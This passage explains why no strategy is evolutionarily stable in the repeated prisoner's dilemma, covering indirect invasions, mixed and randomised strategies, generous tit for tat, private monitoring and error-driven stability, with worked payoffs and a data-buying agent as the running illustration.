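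1. Build a twin that makes the opposite move in that one situation and cooperates from round three on. In every other situation it does what the resident does. The resident and the twin therefore earn the same against each other and against themselves.

2. Build a third strategy, the *sorter*, which opens with the move that a copy would not make. If its opponent then replies as the twin does, the sorter cooperates from round three on. If its opponent replies as the resident does, the sorter defects from round three on.

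3. Compare what the resident and the twin earn against the sorter. They earn the same in round one, because they open with the same move. From round three on, the twin earns R per round and the resident at most P.

Only round two can put the twin at a disadvantage. If the resident's reply is to cooperate, the twin defects and earns more in that round too, so it comes out ahead at any δ above zero.

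If the resident's reply is to defect, the twin cooperates and loses some payoff in round two. The loss depends on the sorter's move in that round, which we can choose. If the sorter cooperates, then from round two on the twin averages R and the resident at most (1 − δ)T + δP, so the twin does better if δ > (T − R)/(T − P). If the sorter defects, the twin then averages (1 − δ)S + δR and the resident at most P, so the twin does better if δ > (P − S)/(R − S). Either sorter will do, so δ only has to exceed the lower threshold.

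When a few twins and a few sorters enter a population of residents, the twins earn more from the sorters than the residents do, and the same as the residents from everyone else. The twins therefore become more common relative to the residents, even though neither twins nor sorters could have done better than the residents if they had entered alone.

The argument applies to ALLD as well as cooperative rules, but only if the resident is deterministic, because a strategy that randomises can leave fewer histories unused.

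### Tit for tat against a more forgiving twin

The sorter is an artificial strategy, but ordinary ones can have the same effect. Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, which Brembs reports, combines TFT and TF2T with suspicious tit for tat (STFT), which defects in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. At δ = 0.9 the average payoffs per round are:

| | against TFT | against TF2T | against STFT |
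|---|---|---|---|
| TFT earns | 3 | 3 | 2.37 |
| TF2T earns | 3 | 3 | 2.70 |
| STFT earns | 2.63 | 3.20 | 1 |

When TFT meets STFT, each keeps retaliating for the other's last defection. TFT's payoffs alternate between 0 and 5, for an average of 5δ/(1 + δ), or 2.37 at δ = 0.9. TF2T does not retaliate against STFT's opening defection. STFT copies that cooperation in round two, and both cooperate from then on. TF2T therefore earns 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round, for an average of 3δ, or 2.70. TF2T earns more than TFT against STFT whenever δ is above 2/3, which is also the threshold at which TFT becomes a Nash equilibrium strategy. So when δ is high enough to protect TFT from any single mutant, TF2T still gains an advantage over it if STFT is also present.

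TF2T gains more the longer STFT survives. STFT earns 2.63 against TFT, less than the 3 that TFT players earn among themselves, so selection removes it from a population that is mostly TFT. Under the replicator dynamics, a single batch of STFT players making up 1% of the population raises the ratio of TF2T to TFT players by only about 0.9% before it dies out. But if mutation keeps supplying STFT, the ratio keeps growing.

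Other mutants favour TFT over TF2T. Against ALLD, TFT averages 0.90 and TF2T only 0.81, because TF2T cooperates twice before it retaliates. That difference is small, so ALLD mutants would have to be about 3.7 times as common as suspicious ones to cancel TF2T's advantage. A mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating has a much larger effect, because it never defects twice in a row and so TF2T never retaliates. TFT averages 2.37 against it and TF2T 1.42. About one such mutant for every three suspicious ones is enough to protect TFT from TF2T. The theorem proves that *some* combination of mutants will favour a twin, but not that mutation will produce that combination.

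If TF2T spreads to more than about 65% of the cooperators, the population's behaviour eventually changes too, because rare STFT players then average more than 3 and selection no longer removes them. The alternating defector does better still, averaging 4.05 against TF2T.

### Bendor and Swistak's defence of retaliation

Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, argued that Axelrod and Hamilton's claim about tit for tat and Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem concern different kinds of stability. Tit for tat is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, but it is neutrally stable at δ = 0.9.

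Neutral stability does little to distinguish TFT from other strategies, because neutrally stable strategies exist for every level of cooperation from none to full. We can infer almost nothing about how a population's members behave from its neutral stability, so Bendor and Swistak compared stable strategies by the size of the invasion each can resist.

Bendor and Swistak's 1997 theorems concern the minimum share of the population that a strategy needs to hold its place under a standard evolutionary dynamic. They proved that this minimum is lowest for retaliatory, conditionally cooperative strategies, rises as strategies become less efficient, and is highest for pure defection. Cooperation backed by retaliation is therefore the easiest equilibrium to reach and the hardest to disrupt.

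ALLD, against which TFT needs only about 6% of the population at δ = 0.9, is not its most dangerous invader. A club whose members recognise one another by an opening defection is harder to resist. A club member defects in round one, cooperates afterwards with anyone who did the same, and defects forever against everyone else. Two members average 2.8 together. A member averages 1.4 against TFT, which averages 0.9 in return. With a share x of TFT players, TFT does better than the club if

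3x + 0.9(1 − x) > 1.4x + 2.8(1 − x),

which requires x to exceed about 54%. ALLD, by comparison, needs more than 94% to hold out against TFT. In very long matches the two figures approach 50% and 100%. TFT can therefore lose nearly half the population to a well-organised invader and still recover, whereas a small cluster of reciprocators is enough to overturn ALLD.

This is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that TFT persists. The minimum share describes how selection acts on a population with a given composition. While everyone cooperates, selection does not act on the ratio of TFT to ALLC players, so chance can reduce TFT's share below any minimum even if no agent has earned more than a TFT player. Bendor and Swistak's theorems support the more modest claim that cooperation is easier to sustain with retaliation than without it.

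TFT treats its twin TF2T exactly as it treats a copy of itself, because it responds only to an opponent's moves against it. Bendor and Swistak's later work, *The Evolution of Norms* (2001), proves that strategies which punish only offences against themselves cannot stabilise behaviour in games of this kind. Stable strategies must also punish players for how they treat third parties. If TFT players could see that a TF2T player had let a defection go unpunished, and punished it for that, TF2T would no longer score as well as TFT.

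This kind of enforcement requires information that the repeated two-player game does not provide. A data buyer would need to know how each seller had treated its other customers and whether that treatment was justified. Bendor and Swistak show that a norm can be stable and still leave everyone worse off than another norm would, although efficient norms withstand larger invasions.

### How always defect gets into a population of tit for tat

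In Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, selection favours the twin as long as the third strategy is present. In an *indirect invasion*, a neutral mutant first becomes common by chance, and its presence then allows a second mutant to arrive and earn more than the resident.

Suppose everyone in a population uses either TFT or ALLC, with a share c using ALLC. They all earn 3. A rare ALLD player averages 1.4 against TFT and 5 against ALLC, so it does better than the rest if

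1.4(1 − c) + 5c > 3,

or c > 4/9, about 44%. For any δ above 1/2, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2δ). It approaches one half as δ approaches 1, so even in an endless match ALLD gains once more than half the population has stopped retaliating.

However, gaining is not the same as taking over. As ALLD spreads, it lowers ALLC's payoff more than TFT's, so TFT becomes more common relative to ALLC. This reduces the supply of victims and may stop the invasion. The replicator dynamics show when it does. Let w be the ratio of TFT to ALLC players and s the ratio of ALLD to ALLC players. If we measure time by τ, which advances in proportion to ALLD's share of the population, the equations at δ = 0.9 become

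dw/dτ = 0.9w and ds/dτ = s + 2 − 1.6w.

Starting from a ratio w₀ and almost no ALLD players, the solution is

s = −2 + 16w₀e^(0.9τ) + (2 − 16w₀)e^τ.

The last term eventually dominates. If w₀ is less than 1/8, its coefficient is positive and ALLD takes over. If w₀ is greater than 1/8, the coefficient is negative, s falls back to zero and ALLD dies out. Rare ALLD players can therefore take over completely only if ALLC makes up more than 8/9 (about 89%) of the population.

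When ALLC starts at between 44% and 89% of the population, ALLD rises and then disappears. If ALLC starts at 60%, for example, ALLD peaks at about 21% and then dies out. By then ALLC, which made the invasion possible, has fallen to about 26%.

In general, ALLD can take over only if ALLC's share exceeds 2 − 1/δ, twice the share at which ALLD begins to gain. Longer matches therefore protect TFT more than the first threshold suggests. At δ = 0.99, ALLD begins to gain when ALLC reaches about 49%, but it can take over only when fewer than about 1% of the cooperators still play TFT.

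In a finite population, chance can still carry ALLC that far. While nobody defects, a single ALLC player's descendants reach 89% of a population of 1,000 about once in 890 cases. Most of these lineages die out, but mutation can keep introducing new ones indefinitely. An early ALLD mutant can interrupt the drift, so the danger is greatest after a long period without defection.

### What resistance to indirect invasion would require

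Some neutral mutants do not help another strategy invade. Suppose the only available strategies were TFT, GRIM and ALLD. GRIM is a neutral mutant of TFT, so chance could replace all TFT players with GRIM players. But ALLD earns 1.4 against either of them, so it could never invade, whatever the mix of TFT and GRIM.

*Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) defines a strategy as robust against indirect invasions if no sequence of neutral mutants can give a later mutant an advantage. This requirement is weaker than being an ESS and stronger than neutral stability. Van Veelen proved that a strategy meets it exactly when the strategy and all the neutral mutants that can follow from it form a particular kind of set. The population may drift within this set, but under the replicator dynamics it returns to the set after a small disturbance.

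TFT is robust in the three-strategy example, where TFT and GRIM form the set, but it is no longer robust when ALLC is added. A developer who simulates a rule against a short list of competitors may therefore find it stable only because the list lacks a suitable neutral mutant.

If the available strategies are unrestricted and δ is high enough, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no robust strategy. Van Veelen reached this conclusion in an earlier working paper. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, prove that for every equilibrium there is a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The mutants on each of these "stepping stone" paths must arrive in a suitable order, but no player has to do worse than the resident at any step.

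The first step is easy to construct if the resident cooperates with its own copy at least sometimes. Van Veelen and García change the resident's reactions so that it no longer punishes defection. In effect, the new strategy plays the same sequence of moves that two residents would play against each other, whatever its opponent does. It earns the same as the resident, but ALLD can exploit it every time it cooperates. For example, this change turns TFT into ALLC.

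### The way out of always defect

The theorem also covers uncooperative equilibria, including ALLD. Two STFT players, or an STFT and an ALLD player, defect in every round, so STFT is a twin of ALLD. STFT would return cooperation, but this makes no difference as long as no other player cooperates first.

In the example from *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the second mutant is *cooperate tit for tat* (CTFT), which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent. ALLD exploits it twice. STFT exploits it once and then copies its cooperation, after which neither defects again. At δ = 0.9, CTFT averages 0.81 against ALLD and 2.70 against STFT, while the two residents average 1 with each other. If STFT's share is y, a rare CTFT player does better than they do when

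0.81(1 − y) + 2.70y > 1,

which means that y must exceed about 10%.

Unlike ALLD's invasion of TFT and ALLC, which can undo itself, this invasion reinforces itself. STFT averages 3.20 against CTFT while ALLD averages 1.76, so as CTFT spreads, STFT becomes more common relative to ALLD, which helps CTFT further. CTFT players also earn 3 with one another. In the replicator dynamics with these three strategies, the population ends up with about 89% CTFT and 11% STFT.

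At these payoffs and this δ, a population needs far less drift to leave ALLD (10%) than to leave TFT (89%). This fits Bendor and Swistak's finding that pure defection is the least robust kind of equilibrium. How much time a population spends cooperating also depends on how often mutation produces each of the strategies involved. According to a working-paper version of the theorem, such paths might be rare in practice, which is why it turns to simulation.

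### Simulations with unlimited automata

To test whether indirect invasions drive change, García and van Veelen needed a very large set of strategies and a process that could reach all of them. They represented strategies as finite automata. An automaton is a list of states. Each state specifies a move and which state to enter next, depending on the opponent's move. ALLD needs one state and TFT needs two. With no limit on the number of states, automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes.

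Every run starts with a population of ALLD players. In each generation, members meet in random pairs and play a repeated game. The program then creates a new generation, choosing each new member's parent with a probability proportional to that parent's payoff. Each new member has a small chance of mutating, which adds a state, deletes one, changes the move in a state or redirects a transition. A series of mutations can turn any automaton into any other.

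The published examples use populations of 512 and 1,024 and payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The continuation probability is 0.75, so matches last four rounds on average. The mutation probability is 1 in 10,000, so a new mutant appears about once every 20 generations in the smaller population and once every 10 in the larger. TFT is a Nash equilibrium strategy in this game, because ALLD averages 1.75 per round against it and an alternating defector 2.29, both less than the 3 that TFT averages against itself.

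The average payoff rose and fell repeatedly as populations moved between defection and cooperation. The larger population changed more smoothly because chance has less effect in it, but it did not settle down.

New mutants constantly appear and vanish, so it takes care to work out what caused each change. García and van Veelen described a population by the fewest strategies that together made up at least 90% of it. A population with 95% TFT players and a changing assortment of mutants therefore still counted as TFT. They then followed each departure from an equilibrium. If one or more neutral mutants came first and a mutant with a strict advantage followed, they counted the sequence as one indirect invasion. If a mutant with a disadvantage spread by luck, they did not count the departure as an indirect invasion.

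They also needed to know whether a common strategy was an equilibrium. An automaton has infinitely many possible opponents, too many to test one at a time, but only finitely many states. Their program therefore calculates the most that an opponent can still earn from each state, updating the figures until they stop changing. An automaton is a Nash equilibrium strategy if no opponent can earn more against it than its own copy does.

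In large populations, Nash equilibrium strategies were common almost all the time. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions when the population exceeded 500, and up to 100% when it reached 1,000. These figures support the theory fairly directly, because selection was strong enough to keep populations at equilibria, and they left mainly by the route the theorem describes.

The exact percentages depend somewhat on the method. A cut-off other than 90% would change which small fluctuations count as departures, and the equilibrium test works only for single strategies, not mixtures. The simulations also imitate biological reproduction, in which offspring copy their parents with small random changes to the code. This kind of mutation finds routes out of equilibrium, but a process that proposes new strategies differently could find them sooner, later or in different proportions.

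Earlier simulations looked more reassuring, partly because they were short. In 1987 Axelrod evolved populations of 20 strategies that remembered three rounds, for between 50 and 150 generations. Many of the strategies resembled TFT, but cooperation sometimes collapsed. In 1993 David Fogel evolved 100 automata with at most eight states, mostly for 200 generations and never for more than 1,000. Cooperation emerged from defection, but the runs were too short to show whether it would last. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations, which ran for up to 90,000 generations, produced repeated cycles.

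### How much cooperation remains

Van Veelen and Garcia (2010) conclude that populations that never settle are still somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average, because of the way strategies are displaced. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) put more weight on the instability. They allowed any finite automaton to arise as a mutant and found that repeated interaction alone led to perpetual oscillation, without high levels of cooperation.

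Both descriptions fit a population that spends long periods at each extreme. But an average can mislead the owner of a data-buying agent, because an agent that performs well while others retaliate may do badly for a long time after the market has drifted towards unconditional cooperation and then collapsed.

More sophisticated rules have the same problem. The theorem places no limit on memory or computing power, so García and van Veelen argue that how new strategies arise matters more than how sophisticated the existing ones are. One example is CAPRI, the three-round rule that no opponent can outscore in a very long match. It specifies a reply to each of 64 possible three-round histories, but two CAPRI players who start by cooperating and never err use only one of these replies. Changes to the other 63 are neutral in a population of CAPRI players, and making all of them cooperative produces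 ALLC.

Those replies remain unused only if nobody ever makes a mistake. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that when errors are always possible, a deterministic strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history.

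## Whether randomising or mixing strategies restores stability

Twins can enter a population of deterministic players because such players never use most of their replies. Players use more of their replies if they sometimes act at random or meet several different strategies. The buyer's developer might therefore hope to keep neutral mutants out by adding randomness to the rule, or by relying on a market that already has a stable mix of rules.

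### Three meanings of "mixed"

Game theorists use the word "mixed" for three different arrangements:

- In a *population mixture*, each agent has one deterministic strategy, but different agents have different ones.
- With a *pre-match draw*, every agent runs the same program, which picks a deterministic strategy at random before each match and keeps to it.
- With *round-by-round randomising*, the program draws a new random number when it has to move, as GTFT does after a defection.

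The route out of ALLD described earlier ends in a population mixture. At δ = 0.9, 17/19 of the players (about 89%) use cooperate tit for tat (CTFT), which cooperates twice before it starts copying, and 2/19 (about 11%) use suspicious tit for tat (STFT), which defects first. In a large population paired at random, this mixture is equivalent to every agent drawing one of the two strategies before each match in those proportions, because an opponent faces STFT in 2/19 of its matches either way and earns the same average payoff.

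A population mixture and individual randomisation stop being equivalent when agents meet their own type more often than chance would produce. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions networks and other spatial structures as causes of such non-random matching. In a population mixture, STFT players then meet one another more often, and they earn only 1 in those matches. If one match in ten always pairs agents of the same type, STFT earns less than CTFT whatever its share of the population, and it dies out. But if all agents draw their strategies before each match, they are all of the same type, so non-random matching does not change how often two of them both draw STFT.

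GTFT could also make its random choices in advance, by drawing a list of the rounds in which it will forgive a defection. Each list amounts to a deterministic strategy. A ten-round match has 512 possible lists, but matches have no fixed limit on their length, so the number of lists is infinite. A proof about mixtures of finitely many deterministic strategies therefore does not cover GTFT.

### Every part of a mixture is already a neutral mutant

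In an equilibrium mixture, every component must earn the same against the mixture. If one earned more than the others, a player could gain by using it all the time, and the mixture would not be an equilibrium. Each component, used alone, therefore ties with the mixture in the first part of the ESS condition. The second part decides whether the mixture i is stable against a component j:

V(i, j) > V(j, j).

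The mixture of CTFT and STFT passes this test if no other strategies exist. Both components earn about 2.97 against it. The mixture earns more against each component than that component earns against itself (2.52 versus 1 for STFT, and 3.02 versus 3 for CTFT). If either strategy becomes too common, selection reduces it. Sex ratios work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes Fisher's argument that the rarer sex has higher fitness, which leads to equal numbers.

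A mixture that includes ALLD always fails. ALLD earns 1 against itself, so the mixture would have to earn more than 1 against ALLD, which no strategy can do. If the mixture ever cooperates with ALLD, it earns less than 1 and ALLD spreads. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a variant of the repeated game.

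A mixed strategy that is stable in a single-round game can lose its stability when players repeat the game. *Best Reply Player Against Mixed Evolutionarily Stable Strategy User* gives an example in which players who always choose a best reply can displace users of a mixed evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Pairs of best-reply players fall into cycles whose payoffs make up for what they lose against the ESS users.

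### Mixtures of finitely many strategies

The mixture of CTFT and STFT is stable only while no other strategy is present. A CTFT player in this population never has to retaliate, because even an STFT opponent cooperates with it after the first round. ALLC therefore earns exactly what CTFT earns in every match, and can replace it by chance. ALLD begins to gain once more than 4/9 of the cooperators are ALLC players, the same threshold as in a population of TFT and ALLC. The mixture is also more directly vulnerable to a strategy that defects once and then always cooperates, which earns 3.13 against it, more than either component does.

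Every finite mixture has unused replies. A player in a mixture of n deterministic strategies can face at most n different sequences of moves, one from each strategy. There are 2ᵗ possible sequences of t moves, so some never occur when t is large enough. Three rounds are enough for seven strategies, because they allow eight sequences. A mutant that changes only the reply to a missing sequence is a twin, so no finite mixture is an ESS at any δ above zero.

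Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable, even if a twin that does equally well does not count against it. Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware extended that theorem to every mixture of finitely many deterministic strategies in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), assuming long-term relationships (a high enough δ).

Mixtures can still look stable in models that allow only a few strategies. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* finds a stable mixture in a game where players take turns, and notes that its stability is partly due to this restriction.

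### Strategies that randomise in every round

If a strategy might either cooperate or defect after every history, two copies playing each other can reach any history, so the strategy has no unused replies and therefore no twins. It still cannot be an ESS, because of the equal-payoff argument.

When two copies of a strategy play each other, one may cooperate in the first round (the victim) while the other defects (the culprit). If the strategy randomises in round two when it is the victim, then in equilibrium both of the victim's moves must have the same expected payoff. Otherwise the strategy would do better by always choosing the move with the higher payoff.

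A mutant that always forgives in this one situation, but is otherwise identical to the resident, earns as much against the resident as another resident does. When two mutants meet, at most one can be the victim. The culprit behaves exactly as a resident would, so the victim's choice again makes no difference to its payoff, and both parts of the ESS condition are ties.

A strategy that never randomises when the two players' histories differ avoids this problem, but it then acts deterministically in those situations and leaves later replies unused, so it has twins again. If the histories never differ, the strategy never randomises against its copy and has twins for the same reason. So if players see each other's moves without error, no strategy is an ESS at any δ above zero.

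In 1994, Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved a stronger theorem in *No strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, which covers strategies that cooperate with any probability after any history. As in the deterministic case, the invaders are two mutants that arrive together. The theorem also requires long-term relationships, so it does not apply at every δ.

Lorberbaum's later paper, *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002), argues that this finding may depend on implausibly perfect players. ESSs do exist if unavoidable noise keeps the probability of cooperating between e and 1 − e, where e is a small positive number. These ESSs use only the two extreme probabilities, so they randomise as little as the noise allows. When e is small enough, exactly three of them have a memory of one round, and they are noisy versions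 of ALLD, GRIM and WSLS. The WSLS version is stable only if defecting against it does not raise a player's score, which rules out payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### How generous tit for tat drifts

GTFT randomises only after a defection, which two copies never produce without errors. Suppose that matches are very long and that GTFT forgives each defection with probability q. ALLD averages

5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

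against it. If GTFT forgives one defection in three, ALLD averages 2.33, well below the 3 that it could have earned by cooperating. ALLD would do better than cooperate only if q exceeded 1/2.

The limit of one in three, which the conditions for a partner also give, comes from the alternating defector. It earns 5 when it defects. When it cooperates in the next round, it earns 3 if GTFT has forgiven it and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore

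(5 + 3q)/2,

which exceeds 3 when q exceeds 1/3. For other payoffs, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula from Per Molander's work in 1985. The limit is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). The entry states that this comes to 25% for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the formula gives 1/3.

Suppose the data buyer and everyone else in the market use GTFT and forgive one defection in five. A lone ALLD player or alternating defector cannot gain. But ALLC earns 3 against GTFT and against itself, the same as GTFT does, and so does GTFT with any other forgiveness probability q. The market can therefore become more forgiving by chance without any change in payoffs.

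Both averages above are linear in q, so only the population's average forgiveness matters, with ALLC counting as q = 1. Alternating defectors gain when average forgiveness exceeds 1/3, and ALLD gains when it exceeds 1/2. If everyone starts with q = 1/5, alternating defectors gain once ALLC exceeds 1/6 of the population, and ALLD gains once ALLC exceeds 3/8. In a population that starts with TFT, the corresponding shares are 1/3 and 1/2. Random forgiveness therefore reduces how much drift a population can withstand.

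Early simulations suggested that GTFT would persist once it took over. The Stanford entry describes a 1992 study in which Nowak and Sigmund let strategies react only to the opponent's last move, with probabilities that were never exactly 0 or 1. Most populations ended up close to ALLD. But if one of the initial strategies was very close to TFT, reciprocators eventually drove out the defectors and were then replaced by GTFT. The population stopped evolving at that point, and when the researchers occasionally introduced other strategies at 1% of the population, those strategies died out.

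In 1993 they let strategies also react to their own last move. After ten million generations, 90% of the runs had reached steady mutual cooperation, but fewer than 8.3% of those populations used TFT or GTFT. The rest used strategies close to WSLS. GTFT had seemed permanent because it had faced a narrow range of competitors.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found cycles among strategies that enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. In sufficiently large populations, extortioners help the population move from selfish strategies to generous ones, but other strategies can then undermine the generous ones.

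### Evolutionary robustness

Almost every strategy has neutral mutants, so one can use a weaker standard than an ESS. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, call a strategy *evolutionarily robust* if selection does not favour the spread of any rare mutant, though neutral mutants may still drift in. When selection is strong, robustness is the same as the Nash condition. When selection is weak, it means that no mutant's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N, a limit they had already applied to zero-determinant strategies.

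Under strong selection in endless matches, a memory-one strategy that randomises after all four outcomes is almost never robust. If a mutant's probabilities differ slightly from the resident's, its payoff against the resident rises or falls in proportion to the difference. When a small increase in some probability lowers the payoff, a small decrease raises it, so some mutant gains unless the change has no effect.

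The exceptions are *equalisers*, which fix every opponent's average payoff at the same level. Every mutant is neutral against an equaliser, so nothing keeps mutants out. In simulations, populations spent less than 0.01% of their time at equalisers.

Apart from equalisers, every robust memory-one strategy always continues mutual cooperation (p_CC = 1), always continues mutual defection (p_DD = 0), or alternates with its own copy (p_CD = 0 and p_DC = 1). Simulated populations spent more than 97% of their time near these types. Robust strategies may still randomise, but only in replies that two copies don't normally use against each other.

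Not every strategy of these types is robust. TFT and GRIM are not, because two copies can stay in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. GTFT is robust at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 if it forgives fewer than one defection in three. By volume, about 43% of the strategies that always continue mutual cooperation are robust, compared with about 10% of those that always continue mutual defection. This favours cooperation but does not stop drift. ALLC is not robust, but it also continues mutual cooperation and can enter a population of GTFT players neutrally.

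Weak selection sets a stricter limit on forgiveness. In a donation game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, GTFT is an equilibrium as long as it forgives less than two-thirds of defections. Under Stewart and Plotkin's earlier robustness condition, it must forgive no more than about 28% of defections in a population of 100. The most dangerous mutant always defects against GTFT but cooperates with its own copies.

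How much a strategy can safely forgive also depends on the payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin let payoffs mutate along with strategies, and each extra unit of cost added 1.25 units of benefit. Cooperation collapsed because the ratio of benefit to cost kept falling, even though the payoff for mutual cooperation could keep rising. In this example, the limit on GTFT's forgiveness would fall from 2/3 towards 1/5.

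### When players cannot see each other's moves clearly

Suppose the data buyer tests a sample of each file, the test is sometimes wrong, and the seller never sees the result. Theorists call this *private monitoring*. When a test indicates junk, the buyer can't tell whether the seller cheated or the test failed, and the seller doesn't know whether the buyer is about to retaliate. To find a best reply, each would have to estimate what the other has seen.

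A *belief-free equilibrium* avoids this problem. Each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other has seen, usually because the other randomises so that cooperation and defection are equally good. When players are patient and monitoring is almost perfect, such equilibria can sustain nearly full cooperation.

The same indifference lets ALLD in. Take the memory-one strategy (1; 1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) in a very long match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no observation errors. Every opponent averages exactly 3 against it. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. Against ALLD, the strategy cooperates half the time, so ALLD averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, while the strategy itself averages 0.5. If a share x of the population plays ALLD, then

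- ALLD players average 3(1 − x) + x = 3 − 2x, and
- the others average 3(1 − x) + 0.5x = 3 − 2.5x.

ALLD earns more at any share above zero, so even a small group of defectors can take over.

Heller (2017) proves in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that this weakness is general. No belief-free equilibrium is an ESS unless it plays an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other belief-free equilibria also fail a much milder test, which an equilibrium fails only if a chain of takeovers can lead from it to an ESS. Here the chain leads to ALLD, which is an ESS under private monitoring if every signal can follow every action. ALLD players then sometimes see apparent cooperation because of observation errors, so a mutant that responds to it loses payoff.

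*Instability of Equilibria with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Heller, 2015) also covers an equilibrium that V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara designed. The equilibrium divides the match into several interleaved games. At the start of each one, a player chooses at random between ALLD and a trigger strategy, which cooperates until it sees a sign of defection. Because ALLD is part of the mixture, it is a best reply to the mixture and can take over.

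Indifference is also fragile because the probabilities that create it usually depend on δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that must hold at every sufficiently high δ. This requirement makes randomised actions difficult to enforce, yet randomising becomes more important as monitoring gets worse.

Heller's results leave some ways to sustain cooperation. If the players' signals are closely correlated, so that they usually see the same thing, some cooperative equilibria are evolutionarily stable. Communication can also help. In some models, players publicly report what they observed, and the resulting equilibria are neutrally stable because each player has a strict incentive to choose the prescribed action. In the data market, this might mean the buyer shares its test results with the seller. Heller left open whether another mechanism could stabilise cooperation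 without communication when the players' errors are independent.

### What randomness can buy

Randomness makes forgiveness harder to exploit. In a very long match, a player that defects every other round averages 4 points per round against tit for two tats, but only 2.8 against generous tit for tat (GTFT) with a 20% chance of forgiving each defection. Even an agent that has read GTFT's code can predict only the odds of being forgiven.

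Random forgiveness also ends the retaliation that accidents set off between two TFT players. *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (1990) argued for studying strategies that randomise because biological interactions always involve some noise. CAPRI also ends such retaliation, but it uses fixed replies and a longer memory instead of randomness.

Neither benefit helps GTFT against ALLC while everyone cooperates, because GTFT earns more than ALLC only when someone defects. A small but steady supply of defectors could therefore do more than any choice of q to keep ALLC rare.

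## How mistakes, turn-taking and the cost of complexity change the answer

In a data market where every agent intends to be honest, an occasional faulty export will still look like cheating, and agents that retaliate will then act differently from agents that don't. The theorems that rule out an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) assume that such mistakes never happen. They also assume that both players move at the same time and that a complicated rule takes no more resources to run than a simple one. Relaxing these assumptions changes which strategies are stable, but doesn't always favour cooperation.

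### Why mistakes remove neutral mutants

Suppose each intended move goes wrong with a small probability ε. Every finite history then occurs sometimes, so every reply a strategy specifies gets used. If a mutant replies differently from the resident after some history, the difference will eventually affect its payoff.

This is why Boyd's condition in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* works. If a strategy is the best reply to itself after every history, every mutant earns less against it than the strategy itself does. While mutants are rare, nearly all their opponents play the original strategy, so gains from meeting a second mutant can't make up for the loss. The pairs of invaders in Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem therefore fail too.

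Uncooperative strategies can also meet this condition. ALLD does, because a copy of ALLD will defect next whatever has happened, and defecting against it earns P rather than S. Suspicious tit for tat (STFT), the neutral mutant that opened the way out of ALLD, now loses some payoff each time it returns an accidental cooperation. The loss is small. In an endless match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ALLD averages 1 + 3ε against a copy of itself, and STFT, which plays like TFT after the first round, averages 1 + 2ε against ALLD, by the formulas in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007).

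Boyd's cooperative example is a modified version of TFT, because TFT itself fails.

### Tit for tat after one mistake

Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and the seller defects by mistake. In the next round the seller will cooperate, copying the buyer's last move. If the buyer retaliates, as TFT requires, the two take turns defecting, and the buyer averages 5/(1 + δ) from then on. If the buyer cooperates anyway, both return to cooperation and the buyer averages 3. The buyer therefore does better by forgiving whenever δ is above 2/3.

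When δ is below 2/3, retaliation is the better reply, but then an opponent can profit from TFT by alternating between defecting and cooperating. So there is no δ at which TFT is the strict best reply to itself after every history. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) also conclude, in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, that TFT is never an ESS.

Mistakes also speed up TFT's decline. In an endless match, ALLC averages 3 − 4ε against TFT, well above the 2.25 that two TFT players average. Selection therefore favours ALLC in a population of TFT players, so it no longer has to drift in by chance. TFT does not vanish, because it does slightly better than ALLC when almost everyone else plays ALLC. But with mistakes in 1% of moves, the two settle into a mixture that is only about 3% TFT, and ALLD can then enter and average almost 5 against nearly everyone it meets.

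A small change to TFT avoids this. *Contrite tit for tat*, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, keeps track of each player's standing. A player is provoked when it is in good standing and its opponent is not. It loses its good standing by defecting unprovoked and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when provoked, so a player who defects by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without defecting in return.

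The next table shows how two copies of each strategy play each other after the first player defects by mistake, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first player's move is listed first.

| Strategy | Round of the mistake | Following rounds | Points the pair loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | DC | CD, DC, CD, … | 1 per round until the next mistake |
| GRIM | DC | DD, DD, DD, … | 1, then 4 per round |
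| WSLS | DC | DD, CC | 5 |
| Contrite TFT | DC | CD, CC | 2 |

Contrite TFT meets Boyd's condition at these payoffs when δ exceeds 2/3. It also invades a population of defectors as well as TFT does.

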